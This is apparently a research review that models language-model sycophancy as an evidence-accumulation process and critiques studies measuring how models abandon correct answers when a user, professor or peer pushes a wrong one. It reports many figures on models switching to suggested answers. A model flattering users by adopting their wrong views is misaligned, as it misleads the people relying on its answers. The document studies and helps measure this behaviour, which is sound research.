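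Results from different kinds of traces should also be analyzed separately. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering at first seemed to raise the error rate from 5.3% to 30.3%. The increase came from pooling three groups of traces whose error rates stayed close to 0%, 0% and 94% at every steering strength. Steering in a random direction had just as much effect.

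## How social pressure could enter the model

If an accumulator describes reasoning traces well enough, a researcher can fit it to traces with and without a user's opinion and see which parameter changes. In the train example, suppose the user adds "I think it's 16:05", which is wrong, before the model starts to reason. Besides the starting point, the drift and the bound for 16:05, the remark could change the weight of later evidence or how soon the model stops checking. All five could make 16:05 more common, but they differ in other ways:

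| What the remark changes | Commitment times | Path of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16:05 wins faster than 16:15 | closer to 16:05 from the first token, by a constant amount |
| Drift | both answers take equally long | same start, then a steadily widening gap |
| Bound for 16:05 | both answers come sooner, especially 16:05 | same path, but traces settle on 16:05 with a weaker preference |
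| Weight of later evidence | depend on when the evidence arrives | the effect of an early remark fades or grows |
| Decision to stop | same time to the first candidate answer, less text after it | same path to the first candidate, fewer reversals after it |

The gap is the difference between the average log-odds with and without the remark, ignoring the bounds. In the leaky competing accumulator, this gap can shrink or grow on its own. Suppose the remark moves the starting log-odds 0.5 closer to 16:05. If suppression exceeds leak by 0.5 per 100 tokens, the gap grows to 0.82 after 100 tokens. If leak exceeds suppression by the same amount, the gap shrinks to 0.30.

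The decision to stop matters because reasoning models often keep checking after their first candidate answer. Suppose 20% of traces first arrive at 16:05 through a slip, and checking catches three-quarters of these slips, so 5% of traces end wrong. If the model catches only half as many slips because the user has already suggested 16:05, 12.5% end wrong.

A remark that only made the model hasty would bring the bounds closer together. With an unbiased start and a drift towards 16:15, this could never reduce the share of 16:15 answers below 50%. With four options, haste should make all the wrong answers more common, not only the suggested one.

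### Same choices, different times

In the baseline accumulator (a = 2, v = 0.5, s = 1), moving the start from 1 to 0.5 lowers the share of 16:15 from 73% to 45.5%. A change of drift can have the same effect. With an unbiased start, the log-odds of the two choices equal va/s², so the same share requires

v = log(0.455/0.545) / 2 = −0.09

Mixtures of the two changes also work, such as a start at 0.75 with a drift of 0.17. The choices on a single question give only one number, which is not enough to determine both the start and the drift.

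The times do separate them. The mean is 0.82 units with the shifted start and 1.00 with the changed drift, and only the shifted start makes 16:05 faster than 16:15. The difference is even clearer if we sort traces by when they commit, counting one unit as 100 tokens:

| Traces that commit at | Share of 16:15, start moved | Share of 16:15, drift changed | Share of 16:15, nearer bound for 16:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
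| 25 tokens | 13% | 46% | 48% |
| 50 tokens | 52% | 46% | 64% |
| 100 tokens | 70% | 46% | 67% |
| 200 tokens | 73% | 46% | 67% |

A shifted start mostly affects early commitments. Where a trace began has almost no effect if it is still undecided at 200 tokens, and such traces commit to 16:15 as often as in the baseline. A changed drift affects early and late commitments equally. These figures assume that the parameters are the same in every trace. If they vary, the share of traces committing to 16:15 can change with time even without a remark, so traces with a remark have to be compared with traces of the same question without one.

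The nearer bound, at 0.57 instead of 0, is harder to identify in people. Only the distances from the start to the two bounds affect choices and times, so moving the bound has the same effect on both as placing the bounds closer together (1.43 apart) and starting 30% of the way up. A token-level readout could distinguish the two cases. With a nearer bound, the forced answer before any reasoning is unchanged, but traces settle on 16:05 when its probability is only 61%, instead of 73%.

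Greater caution also affects the changed drift differently from the other two cases. If each bound moves outwards by 1, the share of 16:15 answers rises from 46% to 79% with the shifted start or the nearer bound. With the changed drift it falls to 41%, because the model has more time to move the wrong way. *Thinking in Vain* describes something similar in people. Its 151 participants judged which group a person belonged to, and most gave far too much weight to stereotypes compared with the sizes of the groups. An accumulator with a biased drift predicted that longer deliberation would help little, and data from 2,428 people in other reasoning experiments matched that prediction for those who were highly biased.

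### Where human studies located social influence

In 2014, Germar and colleagues became the first to use this contrast to study social influence. In two experiments with simple perceptual judgements, they found that other people's opinions changed the drift but not the participants' decision criteria, which include the starting point. They concluded that social influence alters how people take in sensory evidence.

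Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018), in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, reached a different conclusion. In two experiments, with 33 and 36 participants, people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Two arrows on top of the dots supposedly showed what two other players in the room had chosen earlier, but the researchers had made these choices up. From the dots alone, participants were right about 71% of the time. When the two arrows agreed, they raised accuracy if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong.

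Toelch and colleagues compared six diffusion models, in which the arrows affected the starting point, the drift, both or neither. They found strong evidence that the arrows shifted the starting point, but without further instruction the arrows did not change the drift.

On some trials, players had to follow a rule to decide either with the others or against them, and the outcome affected the others' pay. The rule to decide with the others increased the starting-point shift, and the rule to decide against them reduced it. The rule to decide against them also lowered the drift, particularly when a player's mistake could cost the others money.

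Toelch and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reliability of the other players. In the experiments by Germar and colleagues, the others' answers were no better than chance, so following them could not reduce uncertainty. But the arrows in the later study were not very reliable either. They agreed on the right answer in 40% of trials and on the wrong answer in 30%, so when they agreed, they were right only 57% of the time. Two independent players, each with 70% accuracy, would be right 84% of the time when they agreed. Players received no feedback, so they probably relied on what they believed about the others. The explanation could still be correct if it refers to how reliable players thought the others were.

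The models may also have contributed. As Toelch and colleagues describe them, the drift could differ between trials with agreeing and disagreeing arrows, but apparently not between trials with right and wrong arrows. Such a model can show a change in how fast people take in evidence, but not a drift that leans towards whatever the others chose, which is what a biased drift means in the train example. The arrows also appeared at the same time as the dots, and the researchers did not measure which the players looked at first.

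An opinion presented before the stimulus can bias the drift rather than the starting point. In *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*, Large, Pellicano and colleagues (2019) showed 125 children aged 6 to 14 a three-second video of an adviser saying which way a cylinder would turn, followed by the rotating cylinder. Only the 12- to 14-year-olds consistently leaned towards the advice, and their bias was in the drift of the fitted model. In *Social influence and social identity* (2024), a preregistered diffusion analysis of adults likewise found that people's own groups biased the drift more than other groups did, and therefore influenced them more.

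Even a clear result would not show why the opinion had an effect. Chen and Rahnev, in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, had 85 people judge whether a number came from a distribution with a mean of 120 or one with a mean of 140. Before each number, a cue indicated either that one distribution was three times as likely as the other or that a correct answer for one would earn more. Both kinds of cue shifted the starting point and the drift. The cues did not change how anyone perceived the number, so a biased drift does not show that perception changed.

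The two cues resemble two reasons for following a group. The likelihood cue is evidence, while the reward cue only makes one answer more attractive. Since both cues affected the same two parameters, fitting the model to a reasoning model's traces could show which parameters social pressure affected without showing whether the reasoning model treated the group's opinion as evidence.

### When a suggestion is evidence

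A user's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. When two options are equally likely, a user who is right with probability r provides log(r/(1 − r)) of evidence. In the baseline accumulator, the log-odds equal the distance of x from the midpoint, so moving the start from 1 to 0.5 changes the log-odds by 0.5, which is the appropriate response to a user who is right 62% of the time.

When that user is wrong, the model's accuracy falls to 46%. When the user is right, the starting point moves to 1.5 and accuracy rises to 90%. Over all questions, accuracy stays at 73%, but the average decision time falls from 0.92 units to 0.68. An experiment with only wrong suggestions would measure the loss in accuracy but not the benefit. The starting-point shift is a fault only if it is larger than the user's reliability justifies.

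In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate sycophancy from this kind of reasonable updating. They give a language model some evidence and ask how likely an outcome X is. The prompt contains no opinion in the abstract condition, an unspecified person's prediction of X in the third-party condition, and the user's prediction of X in the user condition. The difference in log-odds between the last two conditions measures the extra effect of the opinion coming from the user.

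They also compare the model's answer with the one that follows from its own estimates by Bayes' rule:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

Suppose the model assigns X a prior probability of 50%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if it is false. P* is then 67%. Suppose also that the model reports 70% when given no opinion, 74% when given a third party's and 82% when given the user's. The third party's opinion shifts the log-odds by 0.20, and the user's shifts them by a further 0.47. The distance from P* grows from 3 percentage points with no opinion to 15 with the user's. But if the model had reported 55% with no opinion and 65% with the user's, the user's opinion would have moved it closer to P* for the wrong reason.

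Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts when models predicted how conversations would end, and when they judged whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable. The shifts usually increased error when a model already reacted too strongly to evidence, but could reduce it when the model reacted too weakly.

Their separation is useful but incomplete, because P* uses only the evidence E and gives the opinion no weight. A model that reasonably trusted a well-informed user would therefore also appear to make an error. The comparison with a third party avoids this problem only if the user and the third party are equally reliable. Atwell and colleagues also expect some sycophancy in the third-party condition, because mentioning only one side may hint at what the user thinks. For an accumulator, one could apply the same comparisons to readouts along the trace instead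 of to a single stated probability.

Stating how accurate each source is lets researchers calculate how much weight it should get. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. It then estimated how much weight the models gave each kind of information, where 1 is the Bayesian value. The models gave too little weight to all sources in a medical task, where the stated accuracy was 67%, and in an investment task, where it was 70%. In a legal task, where it was 55%, they gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and the private clue a weight of 0.81.

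The study interprets the excess weight as similar to normative influence, the wish for approval, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small shift. If the weight multiplies the log-odds, a weight of 1.55 means that the models treated advisers who were 55% accurate as if they were 58% accurate. Each level of accuracy appeared in only one task, so the legal setting itself could have caused the shift.

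Bito and colleagues varied the social consequences of an answer instead. In their vote between a banana and an apple, GPT-5.1 conformed hardly any more when its name was attached to its vote, but much more when the vote would also affect a later evaluation. Five of the six models conformed more under evaluation. Five also conformed more when the other voters had seen the room where the fruit would go, so their opinions were somewhat informative.

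In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Bito and colleagues also compared how these changes affected the activations just before the answer. The activations shifted in different directions, which suggests that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. However, any two different sentences in a prompt will probably shift the activations differently. The evidence would be more convincing if one direction predicted conformity across many wordings of the same kind of pressure.

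### The control conditions

In Hu and Qu's no-speaker experiment, six unattributed lines overturned about two-thirds of the models' correct answers. In other control conditions, six neutral reminders overturned 19.7%, so added text had some effect even when it named no answer, and asserting an option that did not exist overturned 15.2%. Rewording each of the six unattributed lines hardly reduced their effect, so the effect did not depend on exact repetition.

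The source could also be something other than a person. When the wrong answer appeared in a retrieved reference, the models abandoned 80.4% of their correct answers, about the same share as when it came from a panel of experts. Even when it appeared in a corrupted log, they abandoned 67.7%. Hu and Qu conclude that a source adds most to an assertion's effect when it makes the assertion look like evidence.

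These were small models that answered without a chain of thought. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* showed with inserted sentences that a forced answer can repeat the latest text even when further reasoning would correct it. The two-thirds figure may therefore be a poor estimate of how often a reasoning model would end with the asserted answer, but fitting a model to readouts still requires the no-speaker control.

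In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested how right and wrong majorities affected four small models. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when their peers were divided and 62.9% when six peers were wrong. Six right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

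The divided group wasn't neutral either, because the right answer was the most popular one in it. Three peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Using this group as the baseline probably overstated the effect of a wrong majority and understated that of a right one. Qu and colleagues also included a group in which all six peers said they were unsure, which would be a better baseline for fitting the model.

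A fit that aims to isolate the user's influence needs at least these conditions:

| Condition | Difference from the condition above it |
|---|---|
| Question alone | |
| Question with neutral text of the same length | added text |
| "The answer is 16:05", with no speaker | the answer's presence in the prompt |
| The same answer from an unspecified person | a speaker |
| The same answer from the user | the user as the speaker |

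Researchers should keep the answer's wording, position and number of appearances as similar as possible across conditions. Each condition that includes an answer also needs a version in which that answer is right. If the remark shifts the starting point by a fixed amount, it should help the model when the answer is right as much, in log-odds, as it hurts when the answer is wrong. Researchers should also shuffle which letter labels each option.

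Two further changes to the prompt would help to interpret a difference between the last two rows. The prompt could state how often the person has been right, so that the expected shift in log-odds can be calculated. It could also vary the consequences of disagreement while keeping that accuracy the same. A model that responds only to the accuracy is using the opinion as information. If the consequences also affect its response, at least part of the effect is normative.

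### A suggestion that stays in the context

The children in the experiment by Large and colleagues had to remember the advice, because the video ended before the cylinder appeared. A reasoning model, by contrast, can attend to the user's remark at every token. So even when the remark comes first, it could bias each step of the reasoning as well as shift the starting point.

A model could turn reasonable trust in a user into a biased drift by counting the user's remark more than once. In the example, a single remark from a user who is right 62% of the time justifies moving the log-odds by 0.5. The changed drift is lower than the baseline by 0.59 per 100 tokens. A model would show the same average change if it counted the remark again every 85 tokens, as though another equally reliable person had agreed with the user each time. A chain of thought that keeps restating the user's view might encourage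 this double counting.

A researcher could test whether the remark has a continuing influence by deleting it partway through a trace and sampling fresh continuations. Suppose a trace is undecided at token 50, with x at the midpoint. If the remark affected only the starting point, 73% of continuations should end in 16:15 with or without it. If the remark affects the drift, the share should be 46% with it and 73% without it. The test works best on traces that have not mentioned the user's opinion, because once the model has written "the user thinks it's 16:05", deleting the remark from the prompt no longer removes that opinion from the context.

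## What token-level measurements show under social pressure

Macar and colleagues came close to the deletion test when they copied reasoning written under a professor's hint into a prompt without the hint. Other studies leave the opinion in the prompt and track the model's preference as it reasons, which provides some of the data needed to fit an accumulator model. But the researchers mostly wanted to detect or reduce sycophancy and did not try to separate a starting point from a drift.

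### Sentences that turn a trace towards the user

Duszenko and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science exam questions. Each question came at the end of an emotional conversation in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In one, a user who has been lying awake before a biology exam suggests that photosynthesis takes place in the cell membrane.

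They took two readouts at the end of each sentence of reasoning. One compared how likely the model was to write "the answer is" followed by each option, which gives the log-odds of the right answer against the user's. For the other, they sampled 20 fresh continuations and recorded the share that ended in the right answer, acc. The importance of the kth sentence is

Imp(sₖ) = acc(s₁ … sₖ₋₁) − acc(s₁ … sₖ)

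In a trace that ends in the user's answer, a sycophantic anchor is a sentence that lowers the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points (an importance of at least 0.50).

The tsunami conversation supplies their main example. The paper gives the change in log-odds for five of the sentences, from which the levels follow:

| Sentence | Content | Change | Log-odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
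| 3 | hurricanes are more related to weather | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| 4 | sedimentation may not be as directly linked | +0.9 | +5.4 |
| 5 | the user's village; "leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation" | −7.8 | −2.4 |
| 6 | earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related" | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| 7 | tsunamis might be more directly linked | −0.6 | −0.6 |

When only the right answer and the user's suggestion are compared, the probability of the right answer falls from 99.5% to 8% over one sentence, sentence 5. Duszenko and colleagues say that the model has committed to the wrong answer by then, but after the next sentence the two answers are equally likely, so by this measure the model had not yet settled on one. The fall of 7.8 in log-odds may also exaggerate how far the model's preference moved, because sentence 5 names the user's answer just before the measurement. Zhou, Rong and Lin showed with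 inserted sentences that this can reverse a forced answer without changing the answer the model finally reaches.

### More anchors than the traces can hold

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Duszenko and colleagues sampled continuations for 509 traces. Of these, 101 ended in the user's answer and 408 in the correct one. They report 1,462 sycophantic anchors and 360 sentences that raised the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points. A strong anchor appeared in 87% of the sycophantic traces but only 13% of the correct ones. They conclude that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many.

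The number of anchors is hard to reconcile with their definition. The importances along a trace sum to the accuracy before the first sentence minus the accuracy after the last, because the intermediate terms cancel, so the sum can't exceed 1. A trace whose accuracy only falls can therefore contain at most two anchors, but the 101 traces contain 1,462 anchors, an average of 14.5 each.

A trace can contain more anchors if accuracy recovers between them. Two drops of 50 points use up the whole range, so at least every third sentence would have to bring accuracy back up. A trace of 20 sentences, roughly the average across the 509 traces, could therefore contain at most 14 anchors. The sycophantic traces may have been longer than average, but accuracy would still have had to rise and fall many times in each. Including anchors from correct traces doesn't solve the problem, because only about 53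 of those traces contain any.

Sampling error is not the explanation either. If the true accuracy is 50% before and after a sentence, two batches of 20 continuations will show a drop of at least 50 points only about once in 900 sentences, which would produce about 11 false anchors in the data set's roughly 10,000 sentences. Scoring errors are a more plausible cause. The same Llama model judged whether each continuation was correct from the first 500 characters of its answer, so a mistake that affected most continuations from one point could look like a large swing.

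Another possibility is that the software compared each point with the trace's final outcome instead of the next point. Every sentence written while most continuations were still correct would then count as an anchor, producing many anchors per trace, mostly near the beginning. This fits an earlier version of the paper, by Duszenko alone, which puts the peak in anchor positions at 5–15% of the trace. But this is a guess, and the published formula doesn't make that comparison. Until someone recounts the anchors from the released data, they are weak evidence that sycophancy depends on a few sudden jumps.

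### Whether the bias builds up gradually

Duszenko and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 74–85%, where guessing gives 50%. To find out when the difference appears, they trained separate probes on each of the 30 tokens leading up to the end of the anchor sentence, and another on the last token of the prompt:

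| Model | End of prompt | End of anchor | Share of the above-chance accuracy already present in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 22% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 68% |

They describe the rise as an incremental accumulation of bias, and say it rules out a bias already encoded in the prompt. If they are right, the rise would directly support a biased drift.

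But probe accuracy is an average over many traces, so sudden jumps at different tokens would produce the same smooth rise. The 30-token window also covers very little reasoning. In the tsunami example, it would fall inside the 45-word anchor sentence. Accuracy rose fastest in the last five tokens, which Duszenko and colleagues call crystallisation. That pattern fits a jump at least as well as a steady drift.

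The early position of the anchors is also a problem for the claim. They appear 5–15% of the way through the trace, which in a trace of 20 sentences means the first to third sentence. If the model commits there, there is little text before that point in which a bias could accumulate.

The conclusion about the prompt is too strong as well. In three of the four models, more than half of the probe's above-chance accuracy was present before the first token of reasoning. Even a probe at exactly 50% accuracy would not rule out a shifted starting point, because detecting the shift requires prompts without a wrong suggestion, and every prompt in the experiment contained one. If every trace in the baseline accumulator starts at 0.5 instead of 1, 54.5% of them end at the user's answer. Those traces start in the same place as the others, so a probe that compares the two groups at the start would find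 no difference.

It is also uncertain what the probes detect. At a lower threshold of 0.20, Llama's probe was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a classifier that used only the words of the sentence. The two were about equally accurate for the larger Qwen model, and the word-only classifier was more accurate for Falcon, at 75.9% to the probe's 67.2%. The paper also reports 79.3% for a Falcon probe on layer 34, but says elsewhere that probes on this layer performed at chance, which is a contradiction.

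### A probe that recognised the question

Some questions produce sycophancy far more often than others, so a probe can seem to predict sycophancy when it is only detecting which question was asked. The blogger haliseker ran into this problem in *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, which tested two of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each model answered 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no, and the user then took the opposite side and asked again. Qwen switched its answer in 31.2% of cases and Llama in 11.9%.

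A first probe predicted the switches with an AUC of 0.788, but knowing only which dilemma the model was answering gave 0.783. After haliseker subtracted each dilemma's average activations, a linear probe reached only 0.54. In another comparison with the same correction, the AUC was 0.571 at the end of the prompt and 0.702 at the end of the reasoning, so some information about the outcome seems to appear during the trace.

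Even 0.702 is low for a point just before the answer, when the preceding text should have mostly determined what the answer will be. haliseker attributes much of the remaining variation to random sampling. A weak probe seems more likely, since Boppana and colleagues' linear probes also predicted the coming answer poorly from a single token. Forcing the model to answer at the same point would show which explanation is right.

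Duszenko and colleagues split their sentences into training and test sets at random, and do not mention keeping sentences from the same trace together. Their probes could therefore have learned to recognise individual conversations. Testing the probes on new questions, and reporting how well the question's identity alone predicts the outcome, would show how much of the 74–85% remains.

*MONICA* (2025) uses activation probes to intervene while the model is still reasoning. Every few tokens, the system calculates a sycophancy score at each layer, and if the highest score passes a threshold, it corrects the activations. It varies the strength of the correction because, according to the paper, sycophantic tendencies fluctuate along the trace. A noisy accumulator would produce fluctuating scores, but so would a noisy probe. The score also measures how sycophantic the reasoning looks rather than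 the log-odds between two answers, so it could not serve as x without further calibration.

Steering experiments of this kind need a control with random directions. In haliseker's pilots, which had about 15 to 29 cases each, several steering methods seemed to have large effects, but these disappeared with about 130 cases. On one borderline dilemma, the model conformed more often whether its activations were pushed along the supposed sycophancy direction, against it, or in a random direction.

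### The lean before the first token

Reading out the two competing answers shows the starting point more clearly. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions with a right answer and a similar number without one. The prompt contained either no opinion, a user's suggestion, or a remark that a Stanford professor thought an option might be true. The suggested option was never the model's original choice, and on questions with a right answer it was always wrong. Each model answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

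The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested answer on questions they had answered correctly without it:

| Model | User, direct | User, after reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
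| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Only o3-mini is a reasoning model, and it does hidden reasoning even when prompted to answer directly. The other models wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. The results therefore show the effects that writing out reasoning can have, but they may not apply to models trained to produce long chains of thought.

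In five of the six models, reasoning made the suggestion less effective. An accumulator with a shifted starting point would behave this way, because the shift would affect a direct answer but evidence accumulated during reasoning would overcome it. But the suggestion came after the question and the options, so part of the apparent shift could be the position effect that Xue and colleagues found in direct answers.

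When Llama reasoned before answering, it switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, in 31% of cases after the user's suggestion and 37% after the professor's, compared with 4–5% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues interpret this as independent reasoning, but it could also mean that Llama's reasoning was unstable. An accumulator with only two bounds could not represent these cases.

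To follow the preference through the reasoning, Feng and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Qwen, Llama and Gemma, none of them reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought at ten evenly spaced points, added the beginning of an answer and recorded

ΔL = score of the original answer − score of the suggested answer

At the last layer, ΔL is essentially the log-odds from a forced answer. With either cue in the prompt, last-layer ΔL already leaned towards the suggestion before the first token of the response. The lean was weaker when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, although the model had not yet written any.

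Feng and colleagues then sorted the questions by the model's final answer with and without reasoning, and averaged ΔL for each group. Where reasoning had corrected a sycophantic direct answer, ΔL moved from the suggestion to the original answer. It moved the other way where the direct answer was not sycophantic but the answer after reasoning was. Where both answers were sycophantic, the lean towards the suggestion grew during reasoning. They conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and is not fixed by the input.

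Sorting the traces by their direct and final answers guarantees much of this result. The direct answer largely determines where ΔL starts, and the final answer largely determines where it ends, so the average has to cross from one side to the other in the first two groups. We would also expect growth in the third group when traces are selected by their final answer. The curves show that an early lean can reverse, but they are weak evidence that the suggestion causes a drift.

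Feng and colleagues classified 1,166 of Qwen's responses to the professor's suggestion on questions with a right answer. Qwen's direct answer followed the professor in 865, and reasoning corrected 638 of those. Reasoning introduced sycophancy in only 11 of the other 301. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning corrected 64 of 222 sycophantic answers but introduced sycophancy in 194 of the other 1,970. Qwen's results fit a large initial shift towards the suggestion followed by a drift back. Claude's do not, because its reasoning moved more answers towards the suggestion than away from it.

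### The kind of pressure and how often it is applied

Experiments that record only final answers cover newer models and more kinds of pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the model answered a question, and then the user pushed a particular answer three times. The models adopted that answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user only repeated it, and slightly less often when the user added a fallacious argument (12.9%) or an emotional appeal (13.2%).

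Of the adoptions in place at the end, 84% took one push from the user, 9.3% took two, and 6.6% took all three. Later pushes could have been less effective, but pooling questions with different adoption rates could also produce this pattern. Suppose every push succeeds 80% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. The first push would then account for 79% of all adoptions, the second for 17%, and the third for 4%, even though all three pushes are equally effective on any given question. Estimating the effect of repetition therefore requires the adoption rates for individual questions.

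In conversations where the user's mood changed, when GPT-5.6 Luna had adopted the user's answer earlier, it dropped that answer by the last turn in 56.5% of cases. Giving in therefore does not work like an absorbing bound across a conversation.

The most important factor was whether the model could check the user's answer. On logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. The models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle reliably and 3.5% of the time when they could.

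An accumulator predicts this kind of difference even if the user's remark always has the same effect. In the baseline model, moving the start from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points when the drift is zero, 12 points when it is 2 and less than 2 points when it is 4. Strong evidence for the right answer can overcome the shift. But this result does not favour accumulation in particular, because we would expect the same difference under any account in which the model checks the user's claim when it can.

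Yang and colleagues also tested two of the models with reasoning at its maximum. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. Claude exceeded its 64,000-token limit on some of the largest problems, and the count omits those replies. On personal choices, where there was nothing to verify, reasoning reduced Claude's endorsement of the user's choice from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

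*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five models that reason about images, using only questions they had first answered correctly. Flatly stating a wrong answer changed the most answers, 58% on average. Appeals to authority changed 45%, and appeals to social consensus changed 40%. Presenting the wrong answer as the user's belief changed about 30%, and expressing strong confidence in it changed about 24%. As in Hu and Qu's experiments, much of the effect does not seem to need a social source.

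They also applied the pressure after the model had written out its reasoning and answered. If the model continued from its earlier total, it would start near the bound for the right answer, so it should be less likely to change its answer at this stage. As predicted, Grok 4.2's share of changed answers fell from 37% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 40% to 51%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's stayed at about 44%.

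The highest rates were on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Before any pressure, the models had answered only 53–66% of these correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Giving up a lucky guess is closer to deferring under uncertainty than to abandoning a known answer. Asking each question several times without pressure, as Duszenko and colleagues did, would have removed many of these guesses.

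### Pressure on the reasoning or on the answer

If pressure acts by changing what the model writes, restoring the original reasoning should restore the answer. Islam and colleagues tested this on questions where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They left the pressure in the prompt but replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written without pressure. This made 79.2% of the answers correct again on mathematics problems, but only 31.4% on the pathology questions.

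The mathematics result suggests that pressure mostly acts through the written reasoning, as expected if pressure biases the drift. However, the restored reasoning was complete and correct, so the model may have copied its conclusion. Restoring only the first half and letting the model continue would be a stricter test. On the pathology questions, the model often sided with the user's claim even with the correct reasoning in place, so the claim must also have affected the final answer directly.

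Studies disagree about whether a model's reasoning goes wrong when its answer does. Islam and colleagues reported that the two nearly always went wrong together. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), however, reports that under repeated pushback, models that reason well most often failed by keeping a correct chain of thought through all eight turns while changing the answer letter to a wrong one. Feng and colleagues saw something similar on questions with a right answer, where the most common fault in sycophantic reasoning was a conclusion that did not follow from the steps before it.

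The judges could explain part of the conflict. Islam and colleagues used judges that saw the reasoning and the answer together, so a wrong answer may have made the reasoning look more sycophantic. The studies also used different tasks and models. Whether social pressure changes the reasoning or only the answer matters when fitting an accumulator. If accumulation ends when the reasoning ends, the model would record a correct decision in every trace where only the answer changes. It would need a separate final step in which the user's opinion can still affect the answer.

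### Starting point, drift and jumps

The evidence is most direct for a shifted starting point, because Feng and colleagues found that models leaned towards the suggestion before any reasoning. This is compatible with the weak results from prompt probes in the other studies, since a probe trained to separate sycophantic traces from the rest can't detect a shift that affects every trace, while a readout of the current answer can. But the three models they measured weren't reasoning models, and nobody has separated the lean from the effect of placing the opinion last.

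A biased drift would help explain why more reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes harms. If evidence from the question outweighs the bias, a longer trace moves towards the right answer, as in the puzzles that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna could solve. If the question supplies little evidence, the bias determines the direction, and more reasoning makes the suggested answer more likely. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found this pattern when models were initially uncertain. With reasoning switched on, all three adopted the user's wrong belief more often. When they were initially right, the effect of reasoning varied between models. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to explain, because reasoning made it more sycophantic even on questions it had answered correctly.

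The readouts do change suddenly, as in the tsunami example, but that example also contains a large reversal one sentence later. An accumulator could reproduce this path only if its increments varied greatly in size. The same path would appear if the forced answer mostly repeated the latest suggestion. The continuations sampled by Duszenko and colleagues could help decide between these explanations, once the number of anchors has been checked. However, their conversations have no matching version without the suggestion, so even a corrected count could not show how much of the movement the user caused.

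## Fitting the models and telling them apart

To tell a shifted starting point from a biased drift, a researcher has to calculate how probable the recorded data are under each. If the data are only each trace's answer and commitment time, the calculation uses the distribution of times at which x first reaches a bound. With readouts throughout the trace, it can use the whole path.

### Fitting choices and commitment times

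Let d be the distance from the start to the bound for the chosen answer, with v positive if the drift leads towards that bound. The probability density of reaching it at time t, without having touched the other bound, is

g(t) = e^(vd/s² − v²t/2s²) · Σₖ (d + 2ka) / √(2πs²t³) · e^(−(d + 2ka)²/2s²t)

where the sum runs over all whole numbers k, and a is the distance between the bounds. The term for k = 0 is the density for a single bound, which Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models*, also give. The other terms correct for paths that reached the other bound first.

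Suppose a trace commits to 16:05 after 25 tokens. Its density is 0.73 if the user's remark moved the start from 1 to 0.5, and 0.47 if it changed the drift from 0.5 to −0.09, so the moved start fits this trace slightly better. For a trace that commits to 16:05 after 200 tokens, the density is 0.029 with the moved start and 0.072 with the changed drift, so the changed drift fits better. Multiplying the densities of all traces gives the likelihood, and maximum-likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make it highest.

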